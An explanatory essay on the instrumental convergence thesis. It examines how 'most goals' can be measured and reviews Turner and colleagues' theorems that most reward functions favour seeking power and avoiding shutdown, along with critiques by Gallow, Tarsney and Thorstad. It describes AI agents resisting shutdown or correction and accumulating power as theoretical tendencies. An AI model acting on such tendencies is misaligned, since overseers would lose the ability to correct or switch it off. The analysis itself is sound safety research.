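# What "most goals" means in claims about convergent instrumental subgoals

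## What the claim says and why "most" needs a measure

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, intelligent agents with very different ultimate goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate objectives, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and gaining power, because these help with almost any goal. Many of the people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the thesis, since it would let them predict something about a powerful AI system without knowing its goals. The thesis is a claim about proportions, usually stated in terms of "most" or "almost all" goals. There is more than one way to calculate such a proportion, and the results can differ a lot.

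A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal is something it wants as a means. Suppose Ana's final goal is to see her sister get married in a town four hours away. Buying a train ticket is an instrumental subgoal, and so is having the money for it. A subgoal is convergent if it serves a large share of final goals. The ticket is useful only to people who want to go to that town, but the money would be just as useful to Ana if she wanted a guitar.

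Decision theorists represent a final goal with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose Ana gives 1 to seeing the ceremony, 0.6 to arriving in time for dinner only, and 0 to missing the day. If she takes the train, she has a 90% chance of seeing the ceremony and a 10% chance of missing the day because the train is cancelled. If she drives, she has a 70% chance of seeing the ceremony and a 30% chance of being delayed by traffic and arriving only for dinner. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the train that is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, and for the car it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option where it is highest, so Ana takes the train. If she gave the dinner 0.8, the car's expected utility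 would be 0.94 and she would drive.

Most of the literature assumes that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. The usual defence is that other agents could exploit a system that did not. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore wastes time and energy driving in circles. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the same assumption but doubts this defence of it. Expected-utility maximisation only describes how an agent pursues its goals and puts no limit on what those goals may be.

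### The two quantifiers

The idea dates from *The basic AI drives*, where Omohundro (2008) argued that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". A drive here is a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The main example in the accompanying talk was a chess-playing robot. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess, so a robot that cares only about chess has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to that one conditional. Omohundro also said in the 2008 talk that having more resources, meaning space, time, free energy and matter, helps "for almost all goals".

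In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording. On this thesis, attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses nearly the same wording, which the philosopher Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*. The main change is that "many intelligent agents" became "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

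"A wide range" is a weaker phrase than "most"; for example, a wide range of people play the oboe, but most people don't. Bostrom used both kinds of phrase, and wrote of "almost any final goal" just before the official statement. Tarsney takes the informal idea to be that a subgoal is convergent if most final goals make it rational to pursue it, so that an agent with a randomly chosen final goal would more likely than not pursue it. This reading is more useful for making predictions, but unlike "a wide range", it needs a number to support it.

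Bostrom's formula also contains two quantifiers (expressions of how many), one for goals and one for situations, which are easy to confuse. Many of Bostrom's qualifications to the thesis concern situations. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that arrives after rivals have taken all the resources within reach may have nothing left to acquire. Situations can also make the claim apply more widely. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips could still acquire resources without limit to keep checking that it has made 32, as long as it didn't have to sacrifice anything it cared about.

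Suppose a subgoal is worth pursuing in 70% of all combinations of a goal and a situation. That could mean that 70% of goals favour it in every situation, or that every goal favours it in 70% of situations and no goal does in the rest. The 70% figure doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to someone about to switch on a particular system in a particular setting. Gallow knows of a natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's possible desires, but not over all the decisions it might face. Gallow therefore specifies a decision and then asks which desires would favour which act. Some of the results hold for any decision, and the others depend on guesses about which decisions a superintelligent agent is likely to face.

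A single counterexample does little to settle whether most goals favour resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk. This refutes the claim that all goals favour resources, but nobody needs to defend that claim. Refuting the claim about most goals would require showing that goals like this one make up at least half of the total.

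### Why counting does not work

There are infinitely many possible goals, so counting them can't show what most of them favour. Ana, for example, could value the dinner at anything from 0 to 1. She drives if she values it at more than two-thirds and takes the train if she values it at less. Each range contains infinitely many numbers, and the numbers in one can be paired off with those in the other with none left over. By count, then, there are as many possible Anas who take the train as who drive. Gallow proves more generally that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other.

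We need a measure instead, which is a rule that gives each part of a space a weight, so that the weights of separate parts add up. Length, area and volume are all measures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that measure theory generalises such quantities. The stretch from 0 to two-thirds is twice as long as the stretch from two-thirds to 1, even though it has no more points in it. A measure that gives the whole space a weight of one is a probability distribution. Given a measure, "most goals favour this subgoal" means that the goals that favour it carry more than half of the total weight. Measured by length, two-thirds of the possible Anas take the train.

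But length depends on the scale we choose. Suppose an agent wants a square plot of land with a side somewhere between 0 and 1 kilometre, and it already holds 0.25 square kilometres, a square with a side of 0.5 kilometres. If we spread the weight evenly over side lengths, half of it falls on sides longer than 0.5 kilometres, so 50% of these goals call for more land. If we spread it evenly over areas, three-quarters of it falls on areas above 0.25 square kilometres, so 75% of them do. The goals are the same in both cases, since wanting a side of 0.6 kilometres is the same as wanting 0.36 square kilometres. The percentages differ because an even spread over sides is uneven over areas, with half of the weight in the smallest quarter of the range.

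Here are the figures for some other starting positions:

| Land already held | Goals that call for more, if side length is uniform | Goals that call for more, if area is uniform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 sq km | 80% | 96% |
| 0.25 sq km | 50% | 75% |
| 0.36 sq km | 40% | 64% |
| 0.64 sq km | 20% | 36% |

For an agent that holds 0.36 square kilometres, "most of these goals call for more land" is true if area is uniformly distributed and false if side length is. The percentages fall from the top row to the bottom row because of the other quantifier, since the situation changes while the goals and the measure stay the same. Measures other than side and area are also possible. For the agent with 0.25 square kilometres, spreading the goals evenly over the square root of the side gives 29%, and a suitable choice of scale can give any figure between 0 and 100%.

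The principle of indifference doesn't settle how to assign probabilities to an agent's unknown goal. It says to give two possibilities equal probability if you have no more reason to believe one than the other, but it doesn't specify what the possibilities are. The nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated this problem by asking how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

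- If the chord starts at a corner of the triangle and every direction is equally likely, the answer is one-third.
- If the chord runs parallel to a side and every distance from the centre is equally likely, the answer is one-half.
- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the answer is one-quarter. (The midpoint has to land in an inner circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area.)

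Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. Philosophers still argue about whether some version of the principle can survive this, but "what share of possible goals favour power?" is ill-posed in the same way until someone specifies what to spread evenly. One response is to look for claims that hold under many measures. Tarsney considers every distribution that treats all outcomes alike (plus two weaker conditions) and finds that this settles some choices but not others.

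### What a measure of goals could stand for

Which measure is right depends on what it is supposed to represent. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a teaching page, gives the example of two coins on display and asks for the probability that exactly one shows heads. If we treat "no heads", "one head" and "two heads" as equally likely, the answer is one-third. If we instead treat the four combinations of the individual coins as equally likely, two of them have exactly one head, and the answer is one-half. Anyone who has tossed coins will prefer one-half. That is correct if somebody tossed these two, because fair tosses give exactly one head about half the time, as anyone can check by tossing them again. If somebody arranged the coins by hand, experience with tossing is irrelevant and we can only guess.

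A measure over goals can represent how an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal should divide their expectations among the possibilities. It can also describe how often a real process, such as training, produces agents with each kind of goal. A measure used in this second way can be factually right or wrong, and experiments can provide evidence about whether it is right.

Bostrom mostly had an ignorance measure in mind. The 2012 paper lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. If its designers succeed in giving it a certain goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If engineers copy it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. The third way, reasoning from convergent subgoals, is the one that could work even for someone who knows "virtually nothing" about the agent's final goals. The ignorance measure therefore becomes less applicable as people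 train a system and learn things about it. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, but calls it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Tarsney likewise offers no argument that the goals of actual AI agents will be close to random.

Writers sometimes confuse these readings. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro admitted some exceptions to the rule that agents will want to preserve their goals. One was an agent that wants its stored utility function to read zero for as long as possible, so its best move is to overwrite that function. Omohundro put this case aside as "probably not the sort of system we want to design". That is a good reason to set it aside if the measure describes what designers build, but not if the measure covers all possible goals, because self-referring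 goals may well be common among them.

The weights could also stand for influence. Suppose an economy has 100 AI agents, of which 10 seek more computing power and 90 don't. By headcount, 10% of the agents seek resources. If those 10 control 60% of the computing power, the figure weighted by influence is 60%, and I expect that figure to matter more for most questions about where the economy is heading. Influence can also shift without any agent changing its goals, since agents that seek resources will sometimes get them.

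### How much the risk argument needs

Tarsney sets out the argument from convergence to catastrophic risk in three steps. First, instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals have a default tendency to seek power. Second, developers will find it hard to be very confident, before they first deploy an agent, that they have trained this tendency out of it. This step draws on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It also assumes that alignment, or getting an agent to want what its developers intend, is difficult. Third, a superhuman agent that wants power as a means would endanger humanity. Humans might lose all control over their future, the agent might use its power to achieve a disastrous final goal, or it might do something terrible while gaining power.

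The share of goals doesn't have to be a majority for this argument to work. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and a much smaller chance would worry many people too. So if the land example were the real case, the gap between 50% and 75% would hardly matter. It matters more for Bostrom's bolder claim in 2014 that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. Gallow targets that claim and concludes that convergence supports it weakly at best. The share of goals also doesn't show how far agents would go in pursuing power. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents would have to pursue power to a catastrophic extent, which is a lot more than finding it useful.

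The weakest step, as far as "most" is concerned, is the one from a share of all possible goals to developers' doubt about one trained system. If the measure expresses ignorance, the step works only to the extent that developers are still ignorant of the system's goals after training and testing it. If the measure describes training, the step needs evidence about what training produces. Some measures put nearly all of their weight on agents that already have as much land as they want. A developer with good reason to think training works like one of those measures could accept that most possible goals favour power and still deploy the system without much worry.

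## Counting reward functions by permutation

The best-known theorems about convergent subgoals come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts from a single goal, shuffles which outcome gets which value, and counts how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. If at least half of them favour staying switched on, whichever goal one starts from, then in the paper's terminology most goals favour staying switched on. This method avoids choosing one measure for all possible goals, and the counting works because a goal over finitely many outcomes has only finitely many shuffled versions.

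### States, policies and discounting

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard models in reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving from any state to any other when the agent takes a given action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives each time it is in that state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

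Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The left exit leads through a doorway to a room with two corners. The agent can stay in the first corner indefinitely, but it can visit the second for only one step at a time. The right exit leads through another doorway to a similar room, where the agent can stay in either corner. The agent can't return to the junction from either room.

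Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives in one step and about 3.5 if it arrives in ten. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher total discounted reward.

The optimal policy can change with γ. Suppose the left doorway gives a reward of 5, one of the corners beyond the right doorway gives 1 on every step the agent spends there, and every other state gives nothing. At γ = 0.8, going left is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 and going right is worth 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 3.2, so the agent should go left. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 4.5 and 8.1, so it should go right. As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy comes to depend only on the average reward per step in the long run.

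### Shuffling which outcome gets which value

Suppose a robot has to choose between two boxes. The first contains a cherry. The second contains a banana and an apple, and the robot can take one of them. It values one fruit at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. There are six ways to assign these values:

| Cherry | Banana | Apple | Box the robot opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | First |
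| 10 | 0 | 5 | First |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Second |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Second |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Second |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Second |

Four of the six versions favour the second box, because the robot opens whichever box has its favourite fruit and the second box has two of the three. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) set out the same six cases for the video game Pac-Man, where the outcomes are dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Pac-Man has to stay alive to eat either fruit, so four of the six versions favour staying alive.

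The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its shuffled versions. Some orbits are smaller than this one. If the values are 10, 10 and 0, there are only three versions. One favours the second box, and the other two rate the boxes equally. Turner and colleagues' definition allows for such ties. Under it, most reward functions favour one choice over another if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour the first choice as strictly favour the second. So at least half of every orbit rates the first choice at least as highly as the second.

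That is a low bar for "most", since an exact 50/50 split would pass. So Turner and colleagues also prove, under a slightly stronger condition, that the reverse comparison fails. But the definition is demanding in that it must hold for every orbit separately, so no set of three values has shuffled versions that mostly favour the cherry.

Listing the versions soon becomes impractical, as ten outcomes already have 3,628,800 orderings, but swapping values avoids the need for a list. In any version where the cherry is the robot's favourite, swapping the cherry's value with either the banana's or the apple's gives a version that favours the second box. The two resulting versions differ, and no other version with the cherry as favourite produces either of them through these swaps. So at least twice as many versions favour the second box as favour the first.

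If the second box held n fruits, there would be n swaps, and at least n times as many versions would favour it as would favour the first box. The second box would therefore be favoured in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit, counting ties in its favour. That is 75% for three fruits and 99% for ninety-nine. Turner and colleagues proved only the bound of one half and asked whether more symmetries would give a higher one. Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do.

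If the smaller side also has several outcomes, n is the number of complete copies of it that fit into the larger side. Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* considers an agent with 2 possible final states if it dies and 51 if it lives. Twenty-five copies fit, so at least 25/26 (about 96.2%) of each orbit favours living. Turner conjectured that the leftover state counts too, which would raise the bound to 51/53, an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points.

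### When one set of futures contains a copy of another

In an MDP the agent chooses a whole future, which may pass through many states. Turner and colleagues describe a future by how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. If the agent reaches a corner on the next step and stays there forever, then at γ = 0.9 it makes 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to that corner. The value of a future is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visits to each state times the reward there.

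Action A's futures contain a copy of action B's if swapping some pairs of states turns every future of B into a future of A. In the example with the two rooms, we can swap the left doorway with the right one and each left corner with a right corner. "Go left and stay in the first corner" then becomes "go right and stay in the first corner", and alternating between the left corners becomes alternating between the right ones. The agent can do both of these on the right. It can also stay in the second corner on the right, but it can't do so on the left. The right side's futures therefore contain a copy of the left side's, but not vice versa.

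The proof then works much as it did for the fruit. Suppose a reward function makes the best future on the left worth 8 and the best future on the right worth 6. Swapping the rewards of the paired states makes going right worth at least 8, because a copy of the best left-hand future is available there. Going left is then worth at most 6, because every future on the left now earns what its copy on the right earned before the swap. So each version that favours the left has a partner that favours the right, and no two versions share a partner. This holds at every discount rate.

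The claim about which action is optimal also requires that the agent have no other route into either region. If there were a third route, swapping the rewards would change its value too, and the argument would fail.

It isn't enough for one action to offer more options than another. Suppose the second box now contains two raffle tickets, and the robot can take one of them. The first ticket has a 70% chance of giving a banana and a 30% chance of giving an apple, and the second has these probabilities reversed. The robot still has one option in the first box and two in the second. Let the three values be 10, 9 and 0.

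- If the cherry is worth 10, the robot opens the first box.
- If the cherry is worth 9, the better ticket is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so it still opens the first box.
- If the cherry is worth 0, it opens the second box.

Each case covers two of the six versions, so four of the six now favour the cherry. No relabelling can turn a certain cherry into a gamble, so the second box doesn't contain a copy of the first. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their conditions hard to meet. They leave almost symmetrical environments, and environments the agent can't fully observe, to future work. Their theorems also assume a finite number of states and, as Tarsney notes, that the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards for individual moments.

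The conditions are easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. The route doesn't matter, so the copy only has to match the states that the agent ends up in or keeps cycling through. In the example, the agent can stay for ever in four places: shutdown, one corner on the left and both corners on the right. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of these, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another place makes that place the best. Turner and colleagues concluded that at least half of the reward functions in every orbit favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli used all three swaps to raise this to at least three-quarters.

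By one estimate, perhaps one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately in a game such as Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible endings. Such figures depend on how many states the model assigns to shutdown and how many to survival. Thorstad reverses the result by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called "Dreamland".

The average-reward theorem is about where agents end up. A robot that moves around a room will probably not settle in the exact centre under most reward functions, but it may well pass through it. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that ends up anywhere else must have avoided shutdown.

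### What POWER measures

Whether any of this amounts to seeking power depends on what power is. Turner and colleagues understand it as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they define a quantity called POWER for each state s:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function and V\*(s) is the highest discounted total reward that an agent starting in s can collect if R is its goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. The discount weights on future steps, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average reward per step. Without this factor, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

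Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in the shutdown state gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. An agent in a corner on the right can pick the better of two corners and stay there. The higher of the two rewards is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of that corner is 2/3.

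On the left, the agent starts in the corner where it can stay. If the other corner has a higher reward, the agent can spend only every other step there. It therefore gets the higher of the two rewards on odd-numbered steps, which averages 2/3, and the left-hand corner's reward on even-numbered steps, which averages 1/2. With γ close to 1, the left-hand corner's POWER is about 7/12, between the other two figures.

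An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that rewards only shutdown, no state has more POWER than shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore apply the same method to whole distributions. They shuffle which states get which rewards and compare the POWER of two states under each shuffled distribution. If one state's futures contain a copy of the other's, it has at least as much POWER under at least half of the shuffled distributions. The right-hand corner has at least as much POWER as the left-hand one under at least half of the distributions, and the left-hand corner has at least as much as shutdown under at least half, but they need not be the same distributions.

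Turner and colleagues found a counterexample showing that optimal agents don't necessarily seek POWER. One move gives the agent eventual access to three final states, and another gives it access to only two of them. If rewards are uniformly random, the first move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. Yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3, because it is the faster route whenever the best final state is one of the two that both moves lead to.

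POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket oddly has the power to win the lottery, since some ticket will win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually come up with. One of their examples has five final states with uniformly random rewards. The agent's POWER by this definition is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five, so an agent can gain power in this sense just by learning.

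The formula doesn't refer to other people. Thorstad points out that an agent could want more POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they haven't proved it. They also say they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking agents will disempower others.

### Retargetable decision procedures

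Few trained AI systems are optimal at anything complicated, so theorems about optimal policies might seem to have little bearing on them. Turner and Tadepalli showed that optimality isn't necessary. They consider any decision procedure that takes in a setting, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of choosing each outcome. The property that matters is retargetability, which one can check as follows:

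1. Pick two sets of outcomes. In the fruit example, set A is the cherry and set B is the banana and the apple.
2. Within an orbit, find all the settings for which the procedure is more likely to choose from A than from B.
3. Look for a single shuffle that turns each of them into a setting for which it is more likely to choose from B. If the same shuffle works in every orbit, the procedure is retargetable from A to B, and at least as many settings favour B as favour A.
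4. Look for more such shuffles. If there are n of them, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B.

The procedure must also accept every shuffled setting as input. This is trivial for three fruits, but it isn't obvious that people could express every shuffled version of a realistic goal.

A satisficer is an agent that settles for anything good enough. Turner and Tadepalli model it as choosing at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. They also consider a minimiser, which always picks the worst option, and a Boltzmann-rational agent, which usually picks the best option but sometimes makes mistakes, with costlier mistakes being rarer. This is how likely each is to choose the banana or the apple:

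| Values of cherry, banana, apple | Minimiser | Satisficer (threshold 3) | Boltzmann-rational agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 5, 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 100% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0% | 100% | almost 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0% | 100% | almost 100% |

Four of the six versions make the minimiser prefer the second box, and four make the Boltzmann-rational agent prefer it. The result for the satisficer is weaker. Two versions make it prefer the second box, none make it prefer the cherry, and in the other four it is equally likely to choose either. This still satisfies the theorem, because two is at least twice zero.

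Each column averages two-thirds, the same as for the robot that always takes its favourite. This result doesn't depend on the agent's rationality, because each procedure distinguishes the fruits only by value. Over the six versions, each fruit has each value equally often, so each is chosen with an average probability of one-third. The second box has two fruits, so its average is two-thirds.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for any procedure whose choices depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the full menu unchanged. The result also covers agents less ambitious than maximisers, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from, say, the best 10% of options and which one researcher had proposed as a safer alternative.

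It matters whether the agent chooses between final outcomes or immediate actions. An agent that picks a final outcome at random will usually pick one that requires it to stay alive, if most outcomes do. An agent that picks each action at random may die quickly. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. They regard retargetability over immediate actions as less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, though also less useful to developers.

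Some procedures aren't retargetable at all. One that always takes the cherry will do so whatever the values are. A learning algorithm can also fail to be retargetable because it isn't capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the reward depends on which items the agent holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, scored zero on this game in published tests, so it never picked up even the first key. Shuffling the items' values would not have changed what it learned or got it out of the first room.

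Now suppose an algorithm can explore the first room, which has a key, and three more rooms, which have a sword, and that every item has a different positive value. If the agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values would make the agent leave to get the sword. At least half of the shuffled versions therefore favour leaving. For an agent that can explore the whole level and always maximises its reward, Turner and Tadepalli prove a bound of three-quarters.

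They speculate from this that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. This argument works only if different reward functions produce agents with correspondingly different goals. Turner later added a note to *The More Power At Stake* rejecting the idea that reward functions are goals. The theorems about retargetable procedures are still correct, but whether a given training method is retargetable is an empirical question.

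### From shares of an orbit to probabilities

The theorems imply nothing about an individual agent whose goal is already known. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, each corner on the left at 2 and each corner on the right at 1. This agent will shut itself down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a right-hand corner would give an agent that goes right, but the first agent has no reason to act on the second agent's values. Thorstad calls this objection motivational inertness. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also treats the 2022 theorem as a result about orbits of objectives, not about any fixed agent.

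To get a probability, one has to add an assumption about how likely each version is. Every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit, so the probability that a random goal favours the second box is a weighted average over orbits:

P(second box) = sum over orbits of P(orbit) × P(second box, given the orbit)

Tarsney calls a distribution symmetric if shuffling the values between outcomes leaves it unchanged. Under a symmetric distribution, all the versions in an orbit are equally likely, so the probability of the second box given the orbit is the share of versions that favour it. In the fruit example, this share is at least two-thirds in every orbit, if ties count in favour of the second box. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at least two-thirds, however the probability is spread between the orbits. By the same reasoning, the bound for n copies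 is n/(n + 1).

Drawing each outcome's value independently from the same distribution, as in the POWER example, gives a symmetric distribution. But the values don't have to be independent. Choosing one fruit at random and giving it a value of 1 and the others 0 also gives a symmetric distribution.

Without symmetry, the step from counting versions to assigning a probability fails. Suppose the robot's designers were trying to build a cherry-picker, so an observer assigns a probability of 45% to each of the two versions in which the cherry is the favourite and 2.5% to each of the other four. Four of the six versions still favour the second box, but the probability that the robot opens it is only 4 × 2.5% = 10%.

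Turner and colleagues state their theorems for every distribution over reward functions, including lopsided ones like this. For a lopsided distribution, they count its shuffled versions, so the theorems still rely on symmetry. This one has three versions, depending on which fruit is the likely favourite, and the probability of opening the second box is 10% in one and 95% in the other two. Two of the three versions favour the second box, as the theorem requires, but the observer has evidence only for the 10% version.

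When a reader of the blog post raised this, Turner replied that the post made no claim about which variants people would actually specify. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes both sets of theorems, goes further in its abstract. It reports that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, then suggests that an agent "would very probably resist correction". That claim about probability requires a distribution over goals that is symmetric, or at least not too far from it.

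The bound of n/(n + 1) gives some idea of how uneven the probabilities within an orbit must be to offset the majority. Suppose there are no ties, and exactly n times as many versions in an orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. The two groups are then equally probable only if the versions that favour accepting shutdown are, on average, n times as likely as the others. If n is 3, modest evidence about the designers' intentions could be enough to justify that ratio. If n is a million, the designers would have to be very good at picking out the rare versions. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so their choice is not a random draw from an orbit. But they add that the versions that don't reward seeking power in harmful ways may be hard to specify.

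## How the environment makes one choice open more outcomes

In the fruit example, most assignments of values lead the robot to the second box because somebody put the banana there. If we move the banana to the first box, four of the same six assignments lead the robot to the first box. The robot and its possible goals haven't changed, so which box most goals lead to must depend on the environment.

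More generally, if one action leaves m outcomes reachable, another leaves k, and the agent's values for them are independent draws from the same distribution, the first action leads to the best outcome with probability m/(m + k). This is true even if the agent doesn't value having options.

### Chess with random scores

Beal and Smith (1994) found an effect of this kind in chess, before anyone had named the instrumental convergence thesis. A chess program typically looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each position it could reach. It then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move that leads to the highest score and its opponent the move that leads to the lowest. This procedure is called minimax. The scores normally reflect factors such as who has more pieces, but Beal and Smith used random numbers instead. When the program looked only one move ahead, it played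 at random. Its play rapidly got stronger as it looked further ahead, even though the numbers contained no information about chess.

A program that searches further ahead also finds more checkmates, which could have explained the improvement. According to Gerd Isenberg's summary of the paper, written from memory in the forum thread *random evaluation perturbation factor*, the experiment addressed this by having the opponent search equally far ahead. The opponent chose its moves at random and scored every position at the end of its search as zero, but it could find checkmates too. It still lost badly, and more heavily at greater depths.

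The explanation is that the highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average, and the lowest is 1/(n + 1). Positions where the program has many moves therefore tend to get high scores, and positions where the opponent has many moves tend to get low ones. Suppose the program looks three moves ahead: its own move, the opponent's reply and its own next move. These are the average scores for four possible first moves:

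| Opponent's replies | Program's moves after each reply | Final positions | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.64 |

The move with nine final positions has a lower average score than the one with six, because it gives the opponent an extra reply. So more reachable outcomes help an agent only if the agent can choose between them.

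Levene and Fenner proved a general version of this in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*. They say one move dominates another if, at every later turn within the search, it leaves the opponent no more choices and the player no fewer. A program with random scores is at least as likely to choose the dominating move as the other, and more likely if any of the numbers of choices differ. The proof assumes that, after a given first move, all positions at the same depth have the same number of legal moves. If every position in the whole game has the same number, the program is equally likely to choose any first move.

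This explains why the program seeks freedom of movement, but seeking it helps the program win only if freedom of movement is useful in chess. Levene and Fenner assume that it is, citing an earlier analysis of chess games that found a strong correlation between how many choices players had and how often they won. They also show that searching deeper doesn't always make good moves more likely.

The effect may be absent in some other games. Beal (1994), in *An Answer*, predicted it in "essentially all games that humans like to play", but with a qualification for Go. The number of legal moves in Go is roughly the number of empty points on the board, which is the same for both players and falls steadily whatever they do. Beal therefore thought that random scores might not help in Go unless one added the number of captured stones to them, but hadn't tried it.

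Later programs search much deeper than those of 1994. In the forum thread *Questions for the Stockfish team*, the developer of the chess program Crafty reported that at its lowest skill setting, which made the scores about 99% random, Crafty still played at a rating of about 1800, roughly the level of a good club player. The developer had expected it to play much worse. Another programmer objected that the remaining 1% was a real evaluation, and got a rating far below 1800 with a similar program. Crafty could also still recognise checkmates and draws, so some of its strength did not come from the random scores.

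Chess is also unusual in that anything good for one player is bad for the other, so a player is always worse off when the opponent has more freedom. In other settings, other agents can give an agent more options. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that an agent might lose options by disempowering humanity, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

### When most goals favour giving up options

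Commenters on Turner's blog posts came up with environments in which most reward functions make it optimal to move to a state with less POWER. In one, a traveller at an airport can stay there indefinitely or fly to any of four islands, which have no flights out. If rewards are uniformly random and the traveller is far-sighted, the airport has a POWER of 5/6 and each island has a POWER of 1/2. But staying at the airport is optimal only if it has the highest reward of the five places. Under the other 80% of reward functions, it is optimal to fly at once to an island, where the traveller has no further choices.

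Another example is a car on a one-way street with five parking places, the last of which represents shutdown. The car can stay where it is or drive on to the next place, but it can't go back. Under the same assumptions, the figures are:

| Parking place | POWER | Reward functions that favour driving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5/6 | 80% |
| Second | 4/5 | 75% |
| Third | 3/4 | 67% |
| Fourth | 2/3 | 50% |
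| Last | 1/2 | – |

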